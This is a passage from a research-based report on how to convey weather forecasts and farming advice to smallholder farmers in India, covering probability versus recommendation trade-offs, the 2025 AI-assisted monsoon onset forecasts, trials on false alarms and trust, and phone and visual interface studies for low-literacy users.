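No single instruction is best for both farmers. "Plant" costs A an expected 500 rupees compared with her best choice, and "wait" costs B 1,500. If there are equal numbers of A and B farmers, "plant" is the better instruction, with an average loss of 250 rupees per farmer compared with 750 for "wait". A forecast that everyone understood would reduce the average loss to zero.

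Suppose that a share *m* of the farmers in each group misread the forecast and choose wrongly. The average loss is *m* × (500 + 1,500) ÷ 2, or 1,000*m* rupees. This is less than the 250-rupee average loss from "plant" only if *m* is below 25%. The forecast is better than "plant" by 50 rupees per farmer if *m* is 20%, and worse by 50 rupees if *m* is 30%.

The 25% limit depends on several assumptions. One is that both groups misread the forecast equally often, which matters because a B farmer loses three times as much from a mistake as an A farmer. If only B farmers misread the forecast, it does worse than the instruction to plant once more than a third of them misread it. If only A farmers misread it, it can never do worse than the instruction, because those who misread it plant, as the instruction would have told them to.

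The example also assumes that everyone who misreads the forecast makes the wrong choice. People who guess instead of using the number would be right about half the time, so the forecast would remain better until half of all farmers were guessing. The example further assumes that everyone follows the instruction and that the service has enough information about local costs to pick "plant". If it picked "wait" by mistake, the forecast would be better as long as fewer than 75% of farmers misread it.

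The better choice also depends on the probability. Below 0.2 both farmers should plant and above 0.6 both should wait, so a correct instruction suits everyone and a forecast can only add mistakes. At 0.4, telling everyone to plant and telling everyone to wait both lead to an average loss of 500 rupees, and a forecast does better unless at least half the farmers misread it. A bare recommendation is therefore easiest to defend when the evidence is strong or when users' circumstances hardly affect the right action. For example, a woman whose reading on the CRADLE monitor shows a red light and a down arrow needs urgent care whatever her family earns.

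The cost-loss rule treats a loss of 5,000 rupees as five times as bad as a loss of 1,000. For a family without savings, the larger loss may be far more than five times as bad, because they might have to sell an animal or borrow at a high rate. If B is in that position, he might sensibly wait even though the rule favours planting. Even exact data on every farmer's costs would not show whether he is. The calculation also ignores any effect of one farmer's choice on another, as when a whole district plants the same crop and the price falls, a simplification that Aitken and colleagues also make.

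### How the 2025 monsoon programme built its forecasts

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts designed along these lines to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, with weekly updates by SMS. A team led from the University of Chicago produced the forecasts. Precision Development (PxD), which ran the leaf colour chart trials, led the work on the wording and tested several rounds of messages with farmers (Precision Development, 2025).

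Aitken and colleagues first had to choose an event worth forecasting. A farmer who sows just after sustained rain begins gets a long season and usually a better harvest, but if she sows after an early shower and two dry weeks follow, the seed may die. The team therefore defined the onset of the monsoon as the start of the first five-day wet spell that is heavy enough for the location, provided that no ten-day period in the next 30 days gets less than 5 millimetres of rain. Farmers in focus groups generally did not regard rain in April or May as monsoon rain, so the team counted only dates after the monsoon had reached Kerala, in the far south.

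*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team chose its weather models. They compared six AI models and one conventional physics-based model, and ran several of them on past seasons as far back as 1965, because each place has only one onset a year to test against. They measured the average error in days and counted misses and false alarms, since a false alarm could lead a farmer to sow much too early. No model was best on every measure in every region. Partly for practical reasons, the team chose AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network.

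The raw probabilities from these AI models were not good enough to send. Most of the models were overconfident, meaning that onset happened less often than they predicted. They also could not forecast far enough ahead. Predicting that the rains will start in 15 days and that no dry spell will follow requires a rainfall forecast for the next 45 days, and current AI models have little skill at that range.

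The team filled the gap with rain-gauge records going back to 1900. The chance that the rains will start in a given week depends on whether they have already started, which every farmer can see. For one area at about 18° north, the chance of onset in the week after 26 June is 9% if it is calculated only from how often the rains have started in that week in the past. If the rains have not come by 26 June, the chance is 42%.

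Both figures come from the same records, and they imply that the rains have already begun by that date in roughly 79 of every 100 years. A farmer who is still waiting is in one of the other 21 or so, and in 9 of those the rains arrive within the week. Aitken and colleagues call this the "evolving-expectations" model, because the probabilities for the remaining weeks rise as each dry week passes.

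This update follows from another principle in their framework, that a forecast should incorporate whatever relevant information farmers already have. Some people combine a forecast with what they already know, but others take it at face value. A farmer who had sensibly concluded that rain was likely soon would be worse off for believing a message that put the chance at 9%. Forecasters should therefore not send a forecast that is no more accurate than one based only on what farmers already know. The AI models failed this test at longer ranges when the team used them alone.

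The final forecast blended the two AI models with the evolving-expectations model. For each grid square, a statistical model estimated the probability of onset in each of the next four weeks, or later. It used the updated historical probabilities and the wettest five-day and driest ten-day periods that the AI models predicted. It gave a predicted wet spell more weight at times of year when the rains normally last, and less when a dry spell often follows. Fitting the blend to past seasons also corrected the overconfidence.

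In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the blend's errors for the coming week were about 15% smaller than those of the evolving-expectations model, on a standard measure of probability forecasts. The advantage was smaller for weeks further ahead but lasted for four weeks. These years overlap with the AI models' training data, which could make the blend look more accurate than it is. In tests on 1965 to 1978, the advantage was smaller and lasted three weeks.

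The 2025 monsoon was a demanding test of the programme's forecasts. It reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks from 29 May. According to Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), press coverage had suggested an early monsoon, but the programme's forecasts predicted the pause about three weeks ahead. The whole effort cost about $0.027 per farmer, including the forecasts and message testing.

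Each forecast covered a square 2 degrees on a side, or roughly 200 kilometres, so a calibrated probability for the square could be wrong for a particular village. India's weather agencies have also developed an AI-based model that gives probabilities for more than 3,000 sub-districts, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*. In seven of the 28 squares that received forecasts in 2025, the rains had started, by the team's definition, before the first message went out.

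The programme shows that a government can send calibrated probabilities to tens of millions of people at very low cost. It does not show that the probabilities helped them more than a recommendation would have, because no group received a recommendation for comparison. It also does not show how many recipients understood the odds. In *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*, Harigaya (2025) set out to measure this in the state of Odisha. The team that devised the framework also built and evaluated the forecasts, and one of its members, the economist Michael Kremer, sits on PxD's board.

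### One forecast and opposite responses

An earlier randomised trial provides better evidence on how farmers use a forecast. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) studied 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana in 2022. The researchers assigned 100 villages to receive a forecast of the monsoon's onset, 50 to receive insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 to receive nothing. They surveyed about five households in each village and excluded heavily irrigated villages because the timing of the rains matters less there.

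The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research about 40 days before the rains, early enough for farmers to change crops or rent more land. The institute predicted that the monsoon would probably start between 11 and 19 June, followed by a dry spell until 29 June and then continuous rain. Farmers learned that the forecast had been within a week of the actual start in 37 of the past 50 years, but they did not get a probability for the coming season. Staff delivered the forecast in person, with the backing of ICRISAT, a crop research institute that farmers in the area know well.

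Before anyone heard the forecast, the researchers asked each farmer when she expected the monsoon to arrive. Some expected it up to four weeks earlier than others. The forecast was for an average year, so it was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and a long season, and good news for those who had feared a late start. The researchers divided the farmers into three equal groups by expected arrival date and compared each group with farmers in the control villages who had the same expectations.

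The table combines the overall results from Burlig and colleagues with the land figures from *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. The farm investment index covers land, crops and spending. The table gives changes in the index in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much farmers normally differ from each other.

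| Farmer had expected | Forecast was | Land cultivated | Index of farm investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | Bad news | 22% less | 0.08 SD lower (p = 0.256) |
| Average monsoon | No news | No change | No change |
| Late monsoon | Good news | 21% more | 0.31 SD higher (p = 0.001) |

The fall in the index after bad news could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the good-news and bad-news groups is unlikely to be (p < 0.001). Farmers who received good news were also 36% more likely to grow a cash crop. Those who received bad news seem to have moved some effort off the farm. They were 43% more likely than similar control farmers to run another business, while the good-news group was 36% less likely, though neither result is reliable by itself.

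Food consumption per person rose by 7% across all three groups (p = 0.040). The effects on profits are harder to interpret because floods in July damaged many of the farms. The forecast was also accurate that year, so the trial did not test what farmers do after a wrong one.

An instruction to "plant more this year" would have been the wrong advice for farmers who expected early rain. A service that measured only the average response would also have missed most of what happened, since the increases and decreases partly cancel out. Offering insurance led farmers who expected an early or average monsoon to invest more, but had no detectable effect on those who expected a late one.

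The trial supports Aitken and colleagues' argument less than it may seem to. The farmers responded differently because they held different beliefs about the rain, whereas the argument against bare recommendations is about differences in land, savings and costs. An instruction with a fixed target, such as "prepare your fields for rain from mid-June", might also have led the optimists and the pessimists to change their plans in opposite directions, but nobody in the trial received one. The trial does show that small farmers can use a forecast to make sensible decisions of their own, at least when somebody they trust explains it face to face.

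### Compromises

Proposition 1 compares a probability with a message that has lost information. Aitken and colleagues assume that the service cannot give individual advice. A service that can relax this restriction has other options, and the invented farmers A and B help to show what each option could achieve.

The service could also state the condition on which its recommendation depends, as in "Sow now, but wait if you have fast-growing seed to sow later." This returns the decision to the farmer, who knows what seed she has, without requiring her to understand a probability. It works only if the condition is a fact about herself that she can easily check. "Wait if a delay would cost you less than 30% of what you would lose in a crop failure" is exactly right for every farmer at this probability, but it is almost useless to someone with low numeracy.

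A simple condition will misclassify some people. If it leads 10% of each group to the wrong choice, the average loss is 100 rupees, compared with 250 for "plant". If it misleads more than 25%, "plant" is better, as with a misread forecast. Also, only so many conditions fit in a text message or in a listener's memory.

An automated call could first ask, "Do you have fast-growing seed? Press 1 for yes, 2 for no", and then give one instruction based on the answer. This gives the service the fact it was missing and leaves the farmer even less to interpret than an instruction with a condition attached. It is probably the best option for users with the lowest numeracy when one or two facts largely determine the right action.

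But asking a question requires a channel that takes answers, and some people will hang up. Suppose 60% answer, the question sorts them perfectly, and the remaining 40% hear "plant". The average loss is then 100 rupees, the same as for a forecast that 10% of farmers misread. The answers also have to be honest and current. A farmer may hesitate to tell a government service that she owns a pump if she thinks it could affect a subsidy, and a pump that worked last year may be broken now. Savings and fear of debt are even harder to ask about by keypad.

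**A default with an alternative** recommends what suits most people and gives another option for the rest: "We suggest sowing now. If you could not recover from losing the seed, wait for next week's message." Anyone who finds the choice confusing can follow the first sentence. However, the wrong people may take the alternative. Each B farmer who waits by mistake loses 1,500 rupees, which cancels the gain from three A farmers who rightly wait. With "plant" as the default, the alternative does more good than harm only if A farmers are more than three times as likely as B farmers to take it. The wording of the second sentence matters a great deal, because an anxious reader of either type might think it describes her.

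A service can add the odds to any of these, for example "3 in 10 crops sown now may fail". Users who understand the number can then decide against the recommendation when it does not suit their circumstances, and those who don't understand it can still act on the rest of the message. However, the odds make the message longer, and some users may follow the recommendation without considering them.

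Trials of weather services that include farming advice have had encouraging results, but they don't show which form of message is best. Innovation Commission cites a pest alert for potato farmers in Bangladesh, after which yields rose by 7%, and a phone advisory service in Odisha that raised profits by $4.50 to $13 per farmer on average, and by $30 to $47 in areas with too much rain. It lists how to combine advice with forecasts as an important question for future work. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign farmers to receive a probability, a bare recommendation or one of the compromises. They would ask about each farmer's seed, savings and irrigation beforehand, so that they could judge the farmer's choices against those circumstances.

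## Saying how sure the advice is, and what happens after a wrong forecast

A service that gives farmers the odds can express them as a percentage ("a 30% chance of rain"), as a frequency ("rain in 3 years out of 10") or in words ("rain is possible"). It also has to prepare for wrong forecasts, because dry weather should follow even a calibrated forecast of a 70% chance of rain about 3 times in 10.

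### Percentages, frequencies and words

People can misunderstand a percentage when they don't know what it is a percentage of. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York about what such a forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it rains the next day in 3 out of 10 cases when conditions are like today's. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers picked this meaning from a list of three, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. The most common answer in Europe was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and others chose rain in 30% of the region. When people explained the forecast in their own words, several thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

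Someone who reads a 30% chance of rain as rain for 30% of the day believes that some rain is certain. If the day stays dry, she will think the forecast was wrong, although a dry day was more likely. Such misreadings made little difference to when people would take an umbrella, but a farmer deciding whether to sow has much more to lose. On average, people who understood the forecast would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, and those who misread it would take one at 51% to 54%.

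A frequency such as "3 years in 10" includes what is being counted, which both "30%" and "3 in 10" leave out. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that an antidepressant carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought they would have a problem in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. Patients seemed less anxious when he told them that three to five out of every ten people he treated had such problems.

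Words are easy to say and remember, but each one covers a range of probabilities. In 2002 the Dutch weather institute's website described a 10–30% chance of rain as "almost none" and 30–70% as "possible". Suppose a service used the same words for the risk of crop failure. Farmer A from the earlier example, who should wait above 20% risk, would hear "almost none" at 25% and sow. Farmer B, whose limit is 60%, would hear "possible" both at 35%, when it is right to sow, and at 65%, when it is right to wait. The Dutch scale also paired "possible" with "in some places", which encouraged people to confuse the chance of rain with the area it would cover.

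### Advice with and without a probability

Experiments from psychologist Susan Joslyn's lab compared these formats with plain advice. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes a computer game in which students managed road maintenance through 120 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 of a virtual budget on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting therefore saved money on average when the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%.

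All the students saw a temperature forecast. One group also saw the chance of frost as a percentage, another saw it as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), and a third saw advice on whether to salt. The game had one set of nights with fairly accurate forecasts and another with errors twice as large. The table covers the 150 students who saw the accurate set first. The shortfall is how much worse their choices were than the best available ones, on average per night.

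| Added to the temperature | Shortfall, accurate forecasts | Shortfall, doubled errors | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |
| Advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Nothing | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |

Students who saw a percentage or a frequency did better than those who saw only the temperature, and the two formats worked about equally well. Advice did not reliably improve results, which is surprising because all the students faced the same costs and the advice took those costs into account. A student who always followed the advice would have had no shortfall, so the group's losses came from trusting it too little.

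One reason, LeClerc suggests, is that the advice recommended salting even when frost was fairly unlikely, so most of the salting turned out to be unnecessary. At a 25% chance of frost, for example, good advice to salt looks wrong on three nights out of four. In a second experiment, some students also got an explanation of how the advice was calculated, or of why following it would give better results in the long run. Neither explanation raised trust or improved the average quality of decisions.

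A third experiment combined the advice with a percentage or a frequency, and both combinations led to better decisions than the temperature alone. No group received only the advice, so the evidence that adding a probability improves advice comes from comparing different experiments. The combination may be most useful for unlikely but costly events. In the first experiment, when the chance of frost was 17–23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who did not, although salting was the better choice.

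The participants were psychology students at the University of Washington, about 19 years old on average, who got course credit and could win a little cash. They saw the result of every decision immediately, while a farmer may wait months. Joslyn (2021) states in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* that the benefits of numerical probabilities do not depend on higher education. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, a dissertation that Joslyn supervised, treats it as unclear whether all users benefit equally. Farmers, like these students, probably disregard advice after it has repeatedly seemed wrong, but it is much less certain that a percentage would help someone with low numeracy.

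### The coffee farmers' games

Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), in *Weathering Climate Change*, tested probability forecasts on 1,212 coffee growers in Karnataka, India. In 2023, the growers played two games for small cash rewards. Most had five acres of coffee or less, and 41% had completed higher secondary school. Nearly all could read, so the results may not hold for people who cannot.

In one game, the farmer advised a tea seller who would do better in wet weather. She saw the forecast chance of rain for each of two villages, such as 60% and 90%, chose where the seller should go, and staked one to five points on her choice. In other rounds, the goods sold better in dry weather. The game then drew the weather at random according to the stated probability. In the other game, she decided whether to irrigate or fertilise coffee plants, sometimes with a forecast and sometimes without. The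 higher the forecast chance of rain, the more often the forecast changed her decision.

After a round in which the forecast came true, farmers picked the better village 87% of the time. After a forecast failed, this fell by about 3 percentage points, and farmers staked slightly less. They had no good reason to react this way, because the game's probabilities were exactly right and one round's weather did not affect the next.

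Before playing, 351 of the farmers watched a video about climate change and another that used everyday examples to explain probability and what a forecast percentage refers to. Another 511 watched only the climate video, and the remaining 350 watched a film about the history of coffee. The probability lesson may have helped a little with test questions on probability. In the comparison group, 40% answered correctly, and the share was about 6 points higher among farmers who had the lesson. But the lesson had almost no effect on the share who interpreted forecasts correctly, which was only 16% in the comparison group, and it did not improve scores in the games.

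The gap between 87% and 16% suggests that people can compare two chances without understanding exactly what either one means. A service might therefore do better to say "rain is more likely this week than last week" than to give only a percentage, although the study did not test such a message.

### False alarms in the real service

In 2024 the researchers added rainfall forecasts to an existing phone advice service run by PxD and the Coffee Board of India. Every five days, more than 27,000 farmers received a recorded call with a forecast for the next five days. Farmers in some villages, chosen at random, heard both a probability and an amount, for example, in translation, "There is a 70% chance of rain. 1 inch of rainfall is expected". Others heard only the amount.

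The researchers counted a false alarm when the underlying forecast gave at least a 50% chance of rain and none fell. Farmers answered about 61% of calls after a correct forecast. After a false alarm, they were 9 percentage points (15%) less likely to answer the next call. The drop was only 4.5 points, or about 7%, when the researchers compared each farmer's behaviour after a false alarm with her own at other times, which rules out lasting differences between farmers as the cause. PxD's *Lab-in-the-field and Weather Forecast Service Experiment with Coffee Farmers*, a later summary of the study, reports the smaller figure. After rain that the service had not forecast, the drop was 3.4 points.

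Hearing the probability did not make farmers more tolerant of false alarms. The share of calls answered after a false alarm was 9.8 percentage points lower among farmers who heard the probability and 8.3 points lower among those who heard only the rainfall amount, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This does not fit well with LeClerc's results, in which probabilities reduced the effect of large errors. Many farmers may not have understood the percentage. The wording may also have undermined it, because "1 inch of rainfall is expected" sounds certain even after "a 70% chance".

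Farmers also relied less on the forecasts after a false alarm. In phone surveys, 54% of those whose last forecast had been correct said they had relied on the service for a decision in the past month. The share was about 15 points lower among those whose last forecast had been a false alarm. The drop in answered calls was larger among farmers who disliked risk, grew the more weather-sensitive Arabica coffee or had no working irrigation. These farmers probably have the most to gain from a good forecast.

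A farmer is right to stop listening if the forecasts for her area are poor. Innovation Commission cites work by Rosenzweig and Udry which found that farmers invest more after a favourable monsoon forecast in the parts of India where these forecasts are more accurate. But one dry spell after a 70% chance of rain is weak evidence of a poor forecast, and the coffee farmers reacted to failures even in a game where the stated probabilities were exactly right. So at least some of the drop in answered calls probably happened because farmers trusted the forecasts too little.

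### Why the first forecasts matter most

Farmers whose first five forecasts contained no errors were more tolerant later. A false alarm reduced the share of calls they answered by 8.3 points, compared with 12.9 for other farmers, so the discouragement was 36% smaller. Surendra and colleagues explain this with a model in which trust is a number between 0 and 1. After forecast number *t*, the farmer's new level of trust is

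(1 − *w*) × old trust + *w* × *a*

where *a* is 1 if the forecast was right and 0 if it was wrong. The weight *w* shrinks as the farmer gains experience. In the researchers' illustration it is 0.2 ÷ *t*, so the first forecast has five times the weight of the fifth. A farmer who starts at 0.5 reaches 0.69 after five correct forecasts. If only the fifth is wrong she reaches 0.65, but if only the first is wrong she reaches just 0.54.

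The evidence for this effect is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because the weather determined who got a good start, and neighbours who joined at the same time had the same luck. The service covered only 21 forecast areas, so some other difference between them could explain part of the result.

In about half of the 391 villages that heard probabilities, the researchers also explained the forecasts to farmers in six extra calls over two months. The recording explained that an 80% chance means "it will rain 8 out of 10 times", which leaves unclear what the "times" are. It added that forecasts could be wrong and that farmers should also use their own experience.

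These calls slightly reduced the discouragement from wrong forecasts but lowered overall engagement by 3%. Farmers also answered fewer of the ordinary farming advice calls, probably because they were tired of being called. The researchers estimated that the explanations would have reduced the share of calls answered by nearly 8 percentage points if every forecast had been right, and would have left it almost unchanged only if every forecast had been wrong. In phone surveys, farmers who got the explanations were no more likely to trust the service.

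### When to launch

If early errors do the most damage, a service should start when and where its forecasts are most reliable. The coffee service had planned to forecast seven days at a time but switched to five, partly because the shorter forecasts were more accurate. A team could also run its forecasts privately for a season and check them against the actual weather before sending any.

Even a good service will give many farmers a wrong forecast early on. If each forecast has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, only 59% of farmers will find that their first five forecasts are all correct. At the 73% accuracy that J-PAL reports for the seasonal monsoon forecast in Telangana, that share falls to 21%, and five forecasts would take five years.

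The national monsoon programme was fortunate in 2025, when it correctly predicted the long pause in the rains. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, told Precision Development that the accurate forecast had increased his trust and that he would rely on scientists' information in future. But a lucky first season can also lead people to expect too much, so providers should tell new users that forecasts can be wrong.

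The coffee service told new users that forecasts "are not a guarantee", but it also advertised its record. When the researchers first described the service to farmers in Kodagu district, they said it had correctly predicted rain in the coming week 96% of the time. Such a high score is easier to achieve where rain is common, and a farmer cannot work out from it how often a forecast of rain will be wrong.

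### Wording a forecast before it can fail

The coffee study suggests including the explanation in the forecast, so that users don't need another call to get it. The message could say, "Out of 10 weeks like this one, 7 bring rain to your area and 3 stay dry." This wording explains what the numbers count and mentions the dry weeks before one happens. If the service also gives an amount, it should say that the amount is not guaranteed.

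A recorded call has little room for anything else. Some coffee farmers got a version with advice, and one example listed six fertiliser quantities, three for each type of coffee. A farmer growing one type had to pick out her three and remember them along with the forecast. Surendra and colleagues leave the comparison between forecasts with and without advice to a companion paper.

Designers can test wording before a launch. For the 2025 monsoon messages, the team held focus groups with farmers and ran A/B tests, which compare how different groups respond to different versions. In a focus group, designers might learn that people think a percentage refers to how long a shower will last. They can then use an A/B test to check whether new wording reduces the confusion.

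A message can also show uncertainty by giving a range of dates. One forecast in the government's 2024 pilot gave a nine-day period in which the monsoon was likely to begin. PxD's *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024* records that 850,000 farmers in Telangana were sent this forecast by text, while most of the pilot's 9.45 million recipients got a forecast of total rainfall. A range avoids percentages, but farmers may assume the rains will start by its last day unless they are told that the rains sometimes come later.

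PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that 90% of farmers surveyed after the pilot found the information useful for planting decisions. Like the satisfaction scores in Kenya and Bihar, this does not show that farmers understood the information. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes 2025 phone surveys in three states that covered understanding as well as recall and use.

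The 2025 forecast of the pause was right, so that season provides no evidence about which wording best keeps farmers' trust after a wrong forecast. Researchers could test this with a game like the one in Karnataka. They would give farmers differently worded versions of a forecast, show them that it had failed, and measure how much they staked on the next one.

### What to say after an error

None of these experiments tested a message about a particular wrong forecast. The coffee farmers received explanations on a fixed schedule, whether or not a forecast had just been wrong. After a wrong forecast, a service could begin its next regular call with something like "Last week we said that 7 out of 10 weeks like that bring rain. Yours was one of the 3 that stay dry," and then go straight to the new forecast.

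Farmers who skip that call will miss the explanation, and they may be the ones who most need it. A text message could reach those who can read. The coffee service also has a number farmers can ring to hear the latest forecast, and that recording could start with the same explanation.

The service should check its records before it blames a wrong forecast on chance. That explanation is honest if its 70% forecasts have come true about 70% of the time. If they have come true only half the time, the service needs to correct its probabilities and tell farmers it has done so. It could avoid most false alarms by forecasting rain only when it is almost certain, but then more rain would arrive without warning. Unforecast rain also led coffee farmers to answer fewer calls, and it could wash away fertiliser that a farmer had just applied.

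## Text, pictures and recorded speech compared

The form of a message determines what the user has to do before she can act on it. Suppose a cotton farmer in Gujarat should put 60 kilograms of urea on each bigha, the local unit of land. If the advice comes as text, she has to read it. A picture of a fertiliser sack requires no reading, but she must recognise what the sack stands for. If the advice is in a menu, she also has to guess which heading it comes under. She can listen to a recording without reading or interpreting pictures, but she must still remember the number 60 when she reaches the shop.

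### Interfaces without text

Medhi, Sagar and Toyama (2007), in *Text-Free User Interfaces for Illiterate and Semiliterate Users*, tried to design a computer interface that people unable to read could use without help on their first try. They spent many hours with domestic workers in three Bangalore slums and built a job-search program with simplified cartoons, spoken labels and a help character that looked the same throughout. People in these communities strongly preferred text-free designs to ones with text.

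But in formal tests of the job-search program, people completed very few tasks, even simple ones. Someone may recognise a cartoon of a woman washing dishes without realising that it stands for a vacancy, or that touching it will show the wage. Researchers have since tried video as well, according to a review by Medhi Thies (2015), formerly Indrani Medhi.

A later study by Medhi and colleagues (2011) compared text, graphics and speech on mobile phones with 58 people who read with difficulty or not at all. First-time users with low literacy could not use the text versions, and even people who could read made mistakes with them when new to such services. In a mobile banking task, more people succeeded with graphics than with a spoken dialogue, but those who understood the dialogue finished faster. For health data, a live operator was up to ten times more accurate than a text-based interface,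 and could be cost-effective in countries such as India.

Graphics therefore look like the better choice when nearly everyone has to succeed at the first attempt, as with a payment. However, they need a suitable screen, which many basic phones lack. Some advice is also hard to draw. A picture can show a sack and a field, but "wait until after the next rain" would take several, and users would need to know what order to read them in.

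### Menus are hard even without words

Most services offer more topics than fit on one screen, so designers group them into a hierarchy, in which each heading opens a list of narrower ones. A farmer with aphids on her cotton might have to choose "crop protection", then "insects", then "cotton". To find the advice, she has to categorize her problem the way the designer did.

Medhi Thies, Lakshmanan and colleagues, in *Some Evidence for Impact of Limited Education on Hierarchical User Interface Navigation*, investigated whether navigating a hierarchy is harder for people with little schooling. They gave 60 people from low-income communities in India a literacy test and Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles about visual patterns. The participants then looked for items in a hierarchy that contained no text. People with higher scores on either test navigated it better, so people with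 low literacy were at a disadvantage even without text. The study cannot show that schooling caused the difference. School may teach people to sort things into categories, but people who find such sorting easy may also stay at school longer.

With a plain list, users don't have to guess where an item is. *A comparison of list vs. hierarchical UIs on mobile phones*, by Medhi, Toyama and colleagues, notes that in earlier research, people with low literacy searched best when a computer screen showed every item at once, but that a phone can show only a few at a time. In another comparison, 24 inexperienced users found items faster in a five-page list than in a five-level hierarchy when they could see a screen, but were faster with the hierarchy when they had only audio.

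The reversal makes sense because a listener cannot glance down a list. If a recording takes two seconds to name each of 27 topics, a caller waits 28 seconds on average to hear the one she wants. A menu with three levels of three options takes at most 18 seconds. But she has to choose correctly three times, and if she has a 90% chance of getting each choice right, she will reach her topic on the first attempt only 73% of the time.

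The problem persists with newer technology. IFPRI's *Beyond the model*, an article about evaluating AI advice for farmers, warns that hidden language options and complicated navigation frustrate users and can reduce their trust. If a service has a record of what a farmer grows, it can avoid the menu by sending her a push message about that crop.

### Pressing a key or saying a word

Two experiments published in 2009 reached opposite conclusions about whether speech works better than the keypad for people with little schooling who use IVR menus.

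In *A Comparative Study of Speech and Dialed Input Voice Interfaces*, Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2009) tested 45 farmers in Gujarat, 73% of whom had less than an eighth-grade education. The farmers used Avaaj Otalo, a phone service with farming announcements, old radio programmes and a way to record questions for experts. One group used the keypad and the other said single words such as "radio". Everyone tried three tasks: hearing an announcement (one step), finding a radio programme (two steps) and recording a question (nine steps).

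The keypad group completed 74% of the tasks and the speech group 61% (p < 0.05). The keypad's advantage was especially clear among farmers under 30 and those with less than eighth-grade schooling. The most educated farmers did slightly better with speech (81%) than with the keypad (73%). Speech users rated 49% of tasks as difficult and keypad users 30%, but both groups were about equally satisfied with the service.

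Sherwani and colleagues (2009), in *Speech vs. touch-tone*, tested a health information line with community health workers in Pakistan. Speech did significantly better than the keypad for workers with low literacy and for those who could read well. Literacy affected success with both methods. The project tested its system with 23 volunteers in Umarkot, Sindh, according to the National Academies' *Telephone-Based Speech Interfaces for Access to Information by Nonliterate Users*.

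When they presented their own results, Patel and colleagues compared these two experiments with two others.

| Users | Training | Recogniser accuracy | Better results with | Users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers, Pakistan | Yes | 93% | Speech | Neither |
| Farmers, Gujarat | No | 94% | Keypad | Neither |
| Hospital staff, Botswana | Yes | 100% | No clear difference | Keypad |
| IBM staff, United States | No | About 80% | Keypad | Speech |

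The speech recognisers cannot explain why the studies in Pakistan and Gujarat had conflicting results. Both teams adapted a recogniser built for another language, and the two were about equally accurate. The type of vocabulary is not an obvious explanation either, because callers in both places had to say fixed commands.

Training is a more likely explanation. The health workers had tutorials with a human guide, and *Voice Interfaces for Underserved Communities* (2021) reports that the speech interface worked well after these tutorials. The farmers got only an introduction. They felt awkward saying a single word to a machine, and many people in both groups answered before the beep or not at all. A short lesson could have helped with both problems. The health workers may also have found the menus easier because they worked in health.

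The tasks may also have contributed to the gap. To record a question, a farmer first had to classify it in four steps, by crop and topic among other things. At 94% accuracy per word, the chance of at least one recognition error in four steps is about 22% if errors are independent. Less educated farmers seemed to have particular trouble recovering from errors. Speech users completed 67% of tasks when the recogniser made no errors and 42% when it made one or more. But 67% is below the keypad group's 74%, so a perfect recogniser would probably have closed no more than half of the gap.

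The Botswana study supports this. *HIV health information access using spoken dialogue systems* (Sharma Grover, Plauche and Barnard, 2009) compared speech with keypad input on a phone line that gave information about HIV. A hidden person did the speech recogniser's job, so its accuracy was 100%. The participants also had training, but they still did no better with speech than with the keypad. All of these studies had samples that were small or differed in several ways at once, and none varied training alone.

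For a short menu, the keypad seems the safer choice if the service cannot train its users. All of the Gujarat farmers, including several who could not read at all, understood how to use it without difficulty. When Avaaj Otalo opened to about 50 farmers, they used the keypad for 70% of calls in the first month. Patel and colleagues (2010) report that users of the live service learned the simple menus readily and preferred pressing numbers to speaking. Farmers found single-word spoken commands unnatural. These commands are less necessary now that AI assistants accept whole sentences, although recognition errors still cause problems.

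### Adding an explanation to a printed card

Speech can also supplement text. India's government planned to send out 140 million soil health cards, each listing soil test results and recommended fertiliser doses. Cole and Sharma (2017), in *The Promise and Challenges in Implementing ICT for Agriculture*, showed such a card to about 600 cotton farmers in 12 Gujarat villages. They asked the farmers how much of each fertiliser the card recommended and offered 10 rupees of phone credit for each correct answer.

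Only 2–10% of farmers answered correctly. One difficulty was that the card gave doses per hectare, a unit very few of them knew. Even so, more than 90% expected to trust the recommendations fully or somewhat.

The researchers randomly assigned the farmers to four groups. One group got only the card. Each of the other three also got an audio recording, a video or a visit from an agronomist, together with a sheet that converted the doses to kilograms per bigha. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher the results were in these three groups than in the group that got only the card.

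| | All farmers | Farmers who could not read | Farmers who could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about doses | 36–50 | 12–21 | 40–55 |
| Full trust in the recommendations | 5–11 | 17–25 | Clear rise only with the agronomist |

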